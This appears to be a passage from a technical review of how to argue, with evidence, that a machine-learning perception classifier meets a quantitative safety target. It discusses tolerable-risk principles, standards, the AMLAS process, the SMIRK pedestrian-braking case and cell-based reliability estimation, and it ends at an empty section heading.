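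Zhao and colleagues make the same point about a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Both channels are likely to fail on a "hard" demand, and they regard dividing a reliability target between dependent channels as an open problem. One design they mention pairs the main classifier with a simpler, formally verifiable one that takes over whenever the main classifier's confidence is low. This helps with doubtful images, but not when the main classifier is confident and wrong.

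Adding sensors has the same limitation. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1 per cent. They add that a safety case would need evidence of independence or, more realistically, a limit on the dependence. In their view, rain would probably make the sensors err in different ways, so the system could detect the disagreement, but an object missing from the training data might cause all of them to make the same error.

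The fault tree should therefore use the guard's failure probability given that the classifier has failed, not its average failure probability. If that figure is one half, the required bound on the pmi falls to one in 500,000, and the clean test grows to about 1.5 million demands. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence should assume that the guard always fails when the classifier does, which makes the bound one in a million, the same as with no guard. Credit is easier to justify for a guard that uses a different kind of sensor. The vehicle in the study carries a sonar, which silt affects much less than it does a camera, and the HAZOP row lists acoustic guidance as a mitigation.

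### Choosing the tolerable risk

The target of one hazard in 100,000 missions also needs a basis. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use, each of which requires different data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) matches the main principles to their data sources for road vehicles.

British law uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Developers must keep reducing the risk until the cost and effort of going further are no longer reasonable, so they need to list possible safety measures with the cost and benefit of each. ALARP doesn't set an upper limit on risk, so Bloomfield and colleagues also require the risk to be tolerable. Both requirements are difficult to apply to learned components. Engineers may not know how much an extra network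 or another round of testing would reduce the risk, and the public may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one.

French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Abbreviations for this principle include GALE in English and GAMAB in French. American regulators have a similar rule for new medical devices. To apply the principle, engineers need the safety record of a comparable system or the limits that regulators accepted for it. This is difficult for the first system of its kind, which may have nothing comparable.

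Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a new system must not significantly raise the risk of death for the group of people with the lowest natural death rate. Applying it requires mortality statistics and an estimate of how much the system exposes people to danger. MEM suits trains and cars better than an unmanned underwater robot, which is more likely to damage a pipeline than to harm a person.

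Dong and colleagues find comparison with human performance the most promising option for many learned systems. For road vehicles, it often takes the form of a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated vehicles should do statistically better than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the growing interest in this criterion to a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations. The United Nations regulation of June 2026 also compares driverless systems with a competent human driver.

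The comparison needs accident statistics for people and an estimate of the same risk for the machine. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cautions that automated vehicles may drive differently from people, so human data may not reflect the situations these vehicles get into. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes difficulties in defining unreasonable risk through a positive risk balance. Because an average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, "as safe as the average driver" is an easier target than "as safe as a competent driver". Dong and colleagues cite studies whose targets range from as safe as human drivers to 100 times safer. In the worked allocation, a target 100 times stricter would make the required bound on the pmi 100 times stricter.

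Good statistics on people don't guarantee a useful comparison. In one of their illustrative claims, Bloomfield and colleagues state with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle driven for 1.4 million miles has at most 89 crashes per million miles, while conventional vehicles in the United States have about two.

The natural comparison for the underwater vehicle is with human divers and people who operate robots remotely. Dong and colleagues warn that a lack of data on how well these people perform could prevent the comparison, and they urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting it. Until they do, any figure for the vehicle's top event will be mostly a matter of judgement.

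### Numerical targets in standards

Standards differ in how far they rely on numbers. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, defines the pfd, and Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻⁴ as an example bound for the standard's strictest safety level. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing safety standards could not be applied to learning-based systems and were still being revised. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* notes that two standards for automated vehicles, UL 4600 and PAS 1881, refer to ALARP, and describes "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number.

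ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, is more relevant to a classifier because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system perceives or decides badly. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that the standard permits qualitative criteria but strongly promotes quantitative ones. A developer who adopts a limit on the probability of harm per hour must then estimate the remaining risk numerically. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to do this for a whole vehicle. For each driving scenario, the assessor multiplies the probability of a crash by the severity of its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds up the results. The pmi is defined by a similar sum without the severity factor.

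Betschinske and colleagues explain an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so the example limits false braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions give one collision per 3 million kilometres. The standard suggests using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the target stricter.

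If false braking events happen independently and at a constant average rate, test cars must drive about 9 million kilometres without one to give 95 per cent confidence that the target is met. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the target is too strict in one way, because not every false braking event causes a collision, and too lenient in another, because the comparison ignores the rear-end collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent. They add that the same method requires an infeasible amount of driving at higher levels of automation. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars which drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount may be practical, but it doesn't follow from the risk calculation.

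The braking example also sets a target only for the behaviour of the whole car. To derive a required bound for a classifier from that target, engineers would still need a fault tree and an estimate of how often the car's other sensors would catch a mistake.

### From an aviation target to a single image

Civil aviation has long set numerical safety targets, but Pai explains that engineers have divided them only among hardware parts. Aviation standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead require more rigorous development when a failure would be more serious. Pai departs from this practice by treating a learned detector's poor performance as a basic event with a probability.

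The sign detector for taxiing aircraft from the previous section is part of an emergency braking system. Pai analyses only the system's warnings, not its automatic braking. Pilots are still responsible for spotting the signs, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the warning as minor and allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. The resulting target is for the detector to miss at most two signs in 10,000.

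An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 30 knots travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. If the detector first has to see a sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for its 12 images of the sign.

With a threshold of six detections, the software fails to confirm a sign if the detector misses it in seven or more images. If m is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then:

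P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of two in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires m to be at most 0.1.

Pai then uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one, to calculate how many test images would show that the detector meets this requirement. The test needs at least 26,393 independent samples to keep the chance that the two rates differ by more than 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, below one in 1,000. Since images of the same sign are not independent, the test needs many thousands of different signs or viewing conditions.

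Pai concedes this dependence but keeps the formula, arguing that it only sets the requirements and that testers must then check the detector on realistic sequences of images. This defence works only if they check the requirement for whole signs directly, because a low miss rate per image guarantees little when misses cluster, as in the earlier glare example. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than two signs in 10,000, the software would have to confirm the sign on about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Pai also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

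The numbers are sensitive to modelling choices. An earlier analysis of the same braking system allowed the detector to miss the sign in 19 per cent of images and required only five detections, which Pai considers weakly justified.

Pai contrasts this top-down method with the reliability model of Dong and colleagues, which works from the bottom up by collecting data on a trained component and assessing it repeatedly. Pai is right that measuring a pmi doesn't show how low it needs to be, but this criticism applies better to their calculations than to their whole framework, which puts a HAZOP and a fault tree above the component. Pai's method gives developers a limit for the detector but no evidence that a particular detector meets it.

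## Evidence from how the classifier was developed

Once engineers have set a required bound, they need evidence that the classifier meets it. The earliest evidence is the record of its development, which covers where the images came from, who labelled them, which networks the team tried and how it checked the one it chose. A good record makes a low pmi more believable, but it is much harder to judge from the record how low the pmi is or how confident to be in that estimate.

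### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a process for turning these records into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and gives each an argument pattern in GSN. A team follows the stages alongside ordinary development and returns to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

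| Stage | What the team does | Top claim of the pattern | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Gives the component its share of the system's safety requirements | The component satisfies those requirements in the defined environment | The arguments from the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements for the trained model | The model satisfies the component's requirements | Expert review or simulation of the requirements, results from stage 5 |
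| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks three datasets | The data are sufficient | Data checks, a log of how the team produced the data |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results, development log |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on unseen data, or proves properties of it | The model satisfies each measurable requirement | Test results, proofs, evidence of independence |
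| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system and tests the whole | The deployed component still satisfies its requirements | Integration tests, a log of erroneous behaviour, monitoring |

The stage 1 pattern assumes that the system's hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements. An AMLAS case for the van's classifier would therefore form part of a larger case, such as the one Dong and colleagues outline. In stage 2, the requirements must cover performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues use "robustness" more broadly than it was defined earlier, to mean performing well on inputs that differ from the training data, such as images of flooded roads.

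Stage 3 requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the van, relevant images show signs from the height of its camera, and a complete set includes rain, night and snow. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, and balance means having enough examples of each kind of sign. Hawkins and colleagues give an example of unbalanced data from a model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men.

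The team trains candidate models on development data, compares them on internal test data, and gives the chosen one to separate testers, who hold verification data the developers have never seen. The verification data is needed because the candidate with the best internal test result may have been partly lucky. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates, each with a true error rate of one in 1,000, and tests each on 5,000 images. A typical candidate makes five errors. But if the candidates' errors are independent, there is a better than even chance that at least one candidate makes no more than one error. The team would probably choose that candidate, which would look at least five times better than it is. A development log that records all 20 candidates lets an assessor spot the problem.

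### Meeting requirements without a failure probability

An assessor can complete all six patterns and still have no pmi. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, state that assuring the safety of a component is different from making claims about its reliability or performance, because safety depends on the system and its surroundings. They demonstrate AMLAS on a stop-sign detector, which must:

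- detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres;
- report a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1 per cent of frames;
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These limits apply to individual frames, and the earlier glare example showed that a per-frame rate is a poor guide to performance on whole signs. At ten frames a second, falsely detecting a stop sign in 1 per cent of frames would also mean one false detection every ten seconds, so the rest of the car's software has to filter most of them out.

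In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues combine the three limits into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score rises when a detector finds more of the real signs, reports fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. They require the team to show that a detector with this score meets all three limits. However, the score does not determine a failure probability, because two detectors could both score 0.90 while one missed more signs and the other drew worse boxes.

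The verification data cause a further difficulty. Paterson and colleagues expect these data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Such cases are useful for finding faults, but the error rate on a set that over-represents them is not the pmi. Weighting each condition by its share of real demands, as in the earlier table of sign images, does not correct for this, because images that testers chose for their difficulty are not typical of their condition.

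A team could write the probabilistic claim "with 95 per cent confidence, the pmi is below one in 1,000" into stage 2. AMLAS would then give the claim a place in the argument and a list of supporting documents. The team would still need a separate statistical method, and a test set drawn from the operational profile, to show that the claim is true.

### SMIRK, a complete worked case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the software, data and safety case, which contains all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. They deliberately kept the operational design domain small. It covers a rural road on a clear day, with a car travelling at no more than 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

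SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. It is meant to stop the car from braking hard for something like a traffic cone.

Borg and colleagues' hazard analysis identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. They took most of their numerical limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection, including an example in the AMLAS guidance, and adapted them to SMIRK. They did not calculate the limits from a tolerable rate of collisions. Engineers from a company that was not involved in developing the model tested it on the verification data, and the table gives the main results.

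| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector meets the limit on false detections only with the cage, but the cage makes it miss nearly 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involve one simulated figure, a male construction worker. He was the only adult man in the verification data and did not appear in the training data, so the cage probably classed his clothing as unfamiliar. The cage also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one mistake can prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

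For the measure in the last row of the table, the list of requirements allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues judge the results against a limit of 3 per cent. The complete component's rate of 2.3 per cent is within their limit but exceeds the 1 per cent in the requirements.

The 202,712 images of pedestrians in the verification set come from 1,848 scripted encounters with only three figures: a businesswoman, a child and the construction worker. The scripts cover combinations of speed, angle and distance evenly, not in proportion to how often a driver would meet them. Like the frames from the van's test drive, these images are far from independent demands.

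Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the worst case, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The perception component had worked correctly, but the car had no time to stop. SMIRK also braked in 25 slightly altered versions of these scenarios, and it never braked for the simple shapes that stood in for other objects. Because the 50 pedestrian tests were not random draws from real use, they support less than the same results from independent random draws would, which is only 95 per cent confidence that SMIRK fails to brake in no more than about 6 per cent of encounters.

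In the safety case, the internal test results support the stage 4 claim about development, the independent results support the stage 5 claims about performance and robustness, and the system tests support the stage 6 claim about deployment. At each stage, the argument records only whether the component meets the requirement, so a detector that missed 6.9 per cent of nearby pedestrians would have supported the same claim as one that missed 3.2 per cent. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they acknowledge that their simulator has little variety in non-pedestrian objects.

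### AMLAS-r and changes in the surroundings

Frost or dimmer light can make a component perform worse after deployment. In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues consider AMLAS insufficient for handling such changes and extend it with arguments about reliability, naming the extension AMLAS-r. They describe a component as reliable when possible changes in its operating environment leave its performance "reasonably unaffected".

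Reliability in this sense is closer to robustness than to a low pmi, so a classifier that misread one sign in 50 in both clear and frosty weather would count as reliable. A classifier whose error rate rose tenfold in frost, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, would still meet a pmi bound of one in 1,000. The AMLAS-r question is nonetheless useful for a probabilistic claim, because the pmi depends on both the error rate in frost and how often frost occurs.

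### Splitting the error by development activity

Zhao and colleagues try to connect development activities directly to the pmi. They split a network's generalisation error, which is the same quantity, into three parts:

pmi = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

- **Bayes error** is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the task. It is above zero when the true label is uncertain, for example when people disagree about what a badly faded sign shows. Developers estimate it, at least implicitly, when they decide whether to use machine learning and prepare the data.
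- **Approximation error** is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best one that the chosen network design could produce. Developers reduce it by choosing a suitable design, such as the number of layers.
- **Estimation error** is the gap between the best network of that design and the one that training actually produced. Developers reduce it by training well.

As an invented example, a pmi of nine in 10,000 might consist of a Bayes error of one, an approximation error of three and an estimation error of five. Better training could then remove at most the five in 10,000 due to estimation error.

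The sum is always correct because the intermediate terms cancel. But to measure each part, a developer would need to know the error rates of the best possible classifier and the best network of the chosen design, and both are unknown. The matching of activities to errors is also too simple. If the training set contains no snowy signs, the estimation error may be large however well the training algorithm works, and the remedy is to collect more data.

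Zhao and colleagues compare the goal of development with "possible perfection" in conventional software, where good engineering can justify some confidence that a program has no faults. For a network, the equivalent would be some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are zero, leaving only the Bayes error. They cite research on training methods that find the best settings for a network. This research is weak support, because the best settings for the training images may not be the best on the road. Hawkins and colleagues warn about this problem, called overfitting, in which a model does well on its development data but poorly on new data.

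### From verified neighbourhoods to a probability

Zhao and colleagues' most concrete example starts with formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a network gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a chosen one. For simplicity, they treat each input as a point on a line and assume that every point is equally likely to occur in use.

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10. The verifier proves that the network's label is constant within 0.5 of each of nine chosen points, and these neighbourhoods do not overlap, so they cover nine-tenths of the line. If the network labels the nine points correctly, and the true label does not change within any neighbourhood, errors can occur only in the remaining tenth, so the error rate is at most 0.1. Zhao and colleagues call the uncovered fraction ε (epsilon), so the error rate is at most ε. They describe this as a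 lower bound in the text, but their formula correctly gives an upper bound.

The proof depends on assumptions that could be false. The verifier might have a bug, or a neighbourhood might contain two different signs. Zhao and colleagues represent the assessor's confidence in the assumptions by θ (theta), which gives:

Pr(pmi ≤ ε) = θ

For example, an assessor might allow a 1 per cent chance that the verifier is faulty and a 4 per cent chance that some labels are wrong. These doubts add up to 5 per cent, so the assessor is 95 per cent confident (θ = 0.95) that the pmi is at most 0.1. This is slightly cautious, since the pmi could be below 0.1 even if an assumption failed.

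Zhao and colleagues call the result partial prior knowledge. It sets one limit on the assessor's beliefs without describing them fully, and the assessor can later combine it with operational tests. A separate goal in their template covers monitoring during use, which checks whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold.

If some inputs are more common than others, ε becomes the uncovered share of demands rather than of the line. A gap spanning a tenth of the line might contain 1 per cent of the demands or 30 per cent. An error in the operational profile therefore changes ε, so the assessor also has to include doubt about the profile in θ.

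The method is far harder to apply to images. If each neighbourhood spans a tenth of the range of every input value, covering all possible inputs takes ten neighbourhoods for one value, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so covering every possible image would take 10³⁰⁷² neighbourhoods. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space and so need fewer, but the neighbourhoods in actual proofs are also small. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's label for one image stays the same if its pixel values change by less than 0.06, and point out that this is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain. The van's next photograph of a sign may well fall outside every verified neighbourhood, which would put ε close to 1. Paterson and colleagues add that formal verification cannot yet handle the large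 networks in many industrial applications.

### Where theta comes from

Even with a useful ε, the claim depends on θ. Suppose verification covers all but 0.0005 of the van's demands, which is within the required bound of 0.001. With the same network and proof, an assessor who sets θ at 0.96 can claim the bound with the required 95 per cent confidence, but one who sets it at 0.90 cannot. The remaining doubt can also dominate the expected pmi, as in the earlier example of an average. The proof doesn't limit the pmi if its assumptions are false, so with θ at 0.96 the expected pmi could be as high as about 0.04.

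Zhao and colleagues' method does not set the value of θ. They call justifying it rigorously an open challenge, and suggest drawing on careful questioning of experts and on statistics about how often verification tools make mistakes. They also reasonably point out that every safety case has to deal with confidence in its claims somehow. But most safety cases do not use that confidence in a calculation, where a rough judgement can look like a measurement.

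Zhao and colleagues expect expert judgement and experience from past projects to be unavoidable for development activities other than formal verification. That experience would help most if good development records reliably went with low failure rates. They cite mathematical work that bounds a network's error using facts about how developers built and trained it, but they call the quantitative link for most activities another open challenge. Neither their paper nor the AMLAS guidance of 2021 compares the development records of many classifiers with their later failure rates.

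Individual results show that development choices can affect a model's performance. Hawkins and colleagues report a study of eye disease in which a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote. If the study also used the new labels to score the model, some of the improvement may have come from more accurate scoring.

The evidence from SMIRK is more mixed, because the same development records were a good forecast of verification performance for the detector alone but a poor one for the detector with its safety cage. The detector alone missed 0.28 per cent of nearby pedestrians in the internal test and 0.18 per cent in verification. With the safety cage, it missed 0.31 per cent in the internal test and 3.2 per cent in verification, about ten times the rate.

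Zhao and colleagues suggest a repository of networks built in similar ways, which would have to be large. If 20 earlier networks from the same process had all met their required bounds, the rule for clean runs would give 95 per cent confidence only that the process succeeds at least 86 per cent of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. Confirming each success would take thousands of test demands, and an assessor would still have to argue that the van's classifier belongs in the same group.

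## Evidence from robustness tests weighted by expected use

An assessor who can't get a failure probability from development records can test the finished classifier instead. Dong and colleagues do this with robustness tests. They divide the possible inputs into small regions called cells, measure how often the classifier errs in each, and weight each result by how often inputs from that cell are expected in use. The procedure first appeared in a workshop paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). The preprint of the full framework, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), built a safety argument around it. The basic procedure suits inputs with only a few dimensions, such as points on a plane, and must be modified for images.

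### The core equation

An assessor can add up the pmi cell by cell:

pmi = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, which equals 1 minus the cell's astuteness. The equation is exact if the cells cover every possible input and do not overlap.

This invented example has only four cells:

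| Cell | Probability in use | Misclassification rate | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.010 | 0.0015 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.0100 |
| All cells | 1.00 | | 0.0126 |

The unweighted mean of the four rates is 0.053, more than four times the pmi, because it gives cell D a weight of one quarter when only a twentieth of demands fall in that cell. Dong and colleagues call this mean the average cell unastuteness. It equals the pmi only when every cell is equally likely.

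Developers can also use the contributions to decide which cells to improve first. Halving the error rate in cell D would cut the pmi from 0.0126 to 0.0076. Removing every error from cell A would cut it only to 0.0121, even though cell A receives half of all demands.

An ordinary test set checks the classifier at single points. The workshop paper offers the intuition that the cells enlarge the test set, because testers also check many inputs around each known one. In the slides, Zhao describes reliability as a combination of how well the classifier generalises to a new input from the future profile and how robust it is around that input.

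The equation needs a weight and an error rate for every cell, but the assessor knows neither exactly. Dong and colleagues estimate them in four steps. Their template has a sub-argument for each step and includes the modelling assumptions as side-claims.

### Step 1: dividing the inputs into cells

Testers can count errors in a cell only if they know the correct label there. One label per cell is enough if the cell is so small that the true label never changes inside it. Dong and colleagues choose the cell size using r-separation, the observation that examples with different labels in real datasets lie at least some minimum distance r apart. They estimate r as the distance between the two closest data points with different labels, and then make the cells smaller than r.

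Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1. The dataset has "stop" signs at 0.11 and 0.18 and "give way" signs at 0.31 and 0.45. The closest pair with different labels is 0.18 and 0.31, so r is 0.13, and cells 0.1 wide are small enough that none contains two data points with different labels.

The sub-argument for this step depends on both parts of Assumption 1, either of which can fail: true labels are stable within some distance r, and the available data are good enough to estimate r.

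The true label may have no such stable distance. In the example, it must change from "stop" to "give way" somewhere between 0.18 and 0.31. Unless the change falls exactly on the edge of a cell, some cell contains inputs with different labels, however small the cells are. This doesn't matter if the inputs in between never occur, as with a meaningless blend of two signs. Dong and colleagues believe that a stable distance should exist in any real application whose inputs have a physical meaning. That is plausible for stop signs and give-way signs, which have different shapes by design, but less so when the label depends on a continuous quantity, as when a classifier judges whether a pedestrian is near enough to brake for.

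The estimate of r also tends to be too large, because the smallest distance between differently labelled points can fall but never rise as more labelled data are added. A small dataset therefore tends to produce cells that are too big. A single wrong label has the opposite effect. If somebody labels one of two nearly identical photographs "stop" and the other "give way", r drops almost to zero and the number of cells increases sharply.

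Dong and colleagues accept that r is hard to estimate. They recommend recalculating it as the component collects labelled data in operation and dividing the inputs again if r changes significantly. This will improve later versions of the safety case, but the decision to put the first van on the road still depends on the first estimate.

As with verified neighbourhoods, the number of cells multiplies with every extra dimension. Dong and colleagues took about 0.04 seconds to test each cell in two dimensions. At that speed, with 250 cells along each axis, testing every cell would take 42 minutes in two dimensions, a week in three and five years in four.

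### Step 2: estimating the operational profile

With so many cells, most contain no observed inputs, so an assessor can't estimate their weights by counting. Dong and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each observed input and averages the bumps into a smooth density:

Ôp(x) = 1 / (n · hᵈ) · Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

The observed inputs are X₁ to Xₙ, d is the number of dimensions, K is the shape of the bump, and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. To get a cell's weight, the assessor multiplies the density at its centre, xᵢ, by its volume, v:

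E[Opᵢ] = v · E[Ôp(xᵢ)]

V[Opᵢ] = v² · V[Ôp(xᵢ)]

E is the expected value and V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty whose square root is the standard deviation. Dong and colleagues estimate the variance with a bootstrap. They draw many new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, re-estimate the density from each, and measure how much the results differ.

The choice of bandwidth matters most where data are scarce. Suppose there are four observations on a line, at 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70, the cells are 0.01 wide, and each bump is a flat block that extends a distance h on either side of its observation. When h is 0.1, the cell around 0.25 has a weight of about 0.04 and the cell around 0.50 has a weight of zero. When h is 0.3, all four blocks reach the cell around 0.50, and its weight rises to about 0.017. Smoother bumps make the change less abrupt, but the assessor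 must still guess how common an unobserved input is. In the four-cell example, the classifier made most of its errors in the rarest cell, so a poor guess there could change the pmi greatly.

The main side-claim is Assumption 2, that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. Dong and colleagues say that this may not hold in practice, because developers often collect balanced data so that the classifier learns every kind of input equally well. If a sign dataset has as many snowy images as clear ones, a density fitted to it would greatly overestimate how common snow is.

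They reply that the profile can come from a separate dataset. Its images need no labels, so the van could collect them by driving around with its camera on. Records from earlier products or simulations could also help, with experts adjusting the proportions. The profile could also be re-estimated during operation, which would help if it changes over time. This is a good answer for common conditions, because unlabelled images of them are easy to collect, but the van would still have to drive long enough to encounter rare ones.

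The bootstrap does not protect against unrepresentative data. If the van collected its images in summer, every dataset drawn from them will also lack snow. The variance of the results will be small even though the weight of every snowy cell is wrong. The evidence for Assumption 2 therefore has to come from how the team collected the data.

Dong and colleagues leave some of the supporting claims for this step undeveloped because the density estimator is itself a model learned from data. A full safety case would need a second, smaller argument about that model's data and bandwidth.

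### Step 3: measuring the error rate in each cell

For the van, the sub-argument for this step might run:

- Claim: The estimated misreading rate of each cell, and the variance of that estimate, are trustworthy.
- Argument: Find the cell's true label, then draw inputs from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
- Side-claim (Assumption 3): All inputs in a cell smaller than r share one true label.
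- Side-claim (Assumption 4): In every cell, the classifier is more accurate than random guessing.
- Side-claim (Assumption 5): Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- Evidence: The labelled dataset and the test record for each cell.

Assumption 3 follows from Assumption 1 and has the same weaknesses. It lets the tester find a cell's true label in one of three ways, depending on the type of cell.

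A **normal cell** contains one or more data points with the same label, and the whole cell takes that label. An **empty cell** contains no data points, so the classifier labels a random sample of inputs from the cell, and the most frequent label becomes the "true" one. A **cross-boundary cell** contains data points with different labels, which shows that the cell is too big. Dong and colleagues set its error rate to 1, the worst possible value.

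The treatment of cross-boundary cells is cautious, but it rarely applies. Because the cells are smaller than the distance between the closest differently labelled points, the original data can't produce a cross-boundary cell. One appears only when new labelled data contradict the old estimate of r. Until then, a cell in which the true label changes counts as normal or empty.

Once a cell has a label yᵢ, the tester draws n random inputs from it and runs the classifier M on each. The estimated error rate is the proportion of wrong answers:

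E[λᵢ] = (1/n) · Σ I(M(xⱼ) ≠ yᵢ)

The variance of this estimate is very nearly λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)/n, with the measured rate in place of λᵢ. If 1,000 inputs from cell D produce 200 errors, the measured rate is 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.013.

If a cell's sample contains no errors, this calculation gives a rate of zero and a variance of zero, as if the cell were known to be perfect. By the rule for clean runs, 1,000 clean samples give 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 0.003. In cell A, which receives half of all demands, a rate just below that would add almost 0.0015 to the pmi. The problem is smaller when there are tens of thousands of cells with similar weights, because a widespread rate of one error in 1,000 would show up in many of them.

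Simple random sampling is also slow when errors are very rare, and Dong and colleagues recommend more efficient sampling for such cells. If part of a cell is formally verified instead, they suggest setting the cell's error rate to the proportion that the proof covers. This must be a mistake, since a proof covering 90 per cent of the cell would then give an error rate of 0.9. The cautious value is the uncovered proportion, 0.1.

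Assumption 5 determines which inputs the tester draws. An even spread treats every tiny change to an image as equally likely, including random noise that no camera would produce. On the road, images of a sign differ because of dirt, shadow and viewing angle, and these changes may cause errors more or less often than noise does. Dong and colleagues reply that other researchers make the same assumption and that an assessor with better evidence can use a different distribution. Zhao still lists the choice between random noise and natural variation among the inherent difficulties of assessing these classifiers.

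### The vote in empty cells

Assumption 4 is the weakest of the six because it takes the correct label for an empty cell from the classifier's own predictions. The vote chooses the label that the classifier gives most often, which minimises the measured error rate. Apart from sampling noise, the measured rate for an empty cell therefore can't exceed the true rate, but it can be lower.

Suppose cell D is empty. Out of 1,000 sampled inputs, the classifier labels 800 "speed limit 50" and 200 "stop". The vote makes "speed limit 50" the true label, so the error rate is 0.2 and the pmi is 0.0126. If the sign is really a stop sign, the error rate is 0.8 and the pmi is 0.0426, more than three times as high.

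The faded stop sign from the first section is an even worse case, because the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell. The vote is unanimous, so the measured error rate is zero. In an empty cell, astuteness is therefore the same as robustness.

With two possible labels, Assumption 4 is enough to make the vote correct, because a classifier that beats random guessing is right more than half the time. With three or more labels, the vote can be wrong even when the assumption holds. For example, if the sign is a stop sign and a classifier labels 40 per cent of the cell "stop" and 60 per cent "give way", the vote chooses "give way", even though the classifier beats random guessing among three labels, which would be right only a third of the time.

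The assumption is also stronger than it sounds, because cells are so small that a classifier will often give the same answer throughout a cell. Its accuracy in such a cell is either 0 or 100 per cent, so it is better than random guessing only if it is never wrong there. Assessors who could already show this would have little need for the test.

Dong and colleagues reply that the classifier is fairly good overall, so misclassifications within an empty cell should be rare. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong if the classifier has "failure regions" where it does worse than random guessing. In that case, they suggest finding a way to detect these regions or paying people to label more inputs. The labelers could start with the empty cells that have the largest weights. In the four-cell example, one human label for cell D would settle whether the pmi is 0.0126 or 0.0426.

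### Step 4: assembling the upper bound

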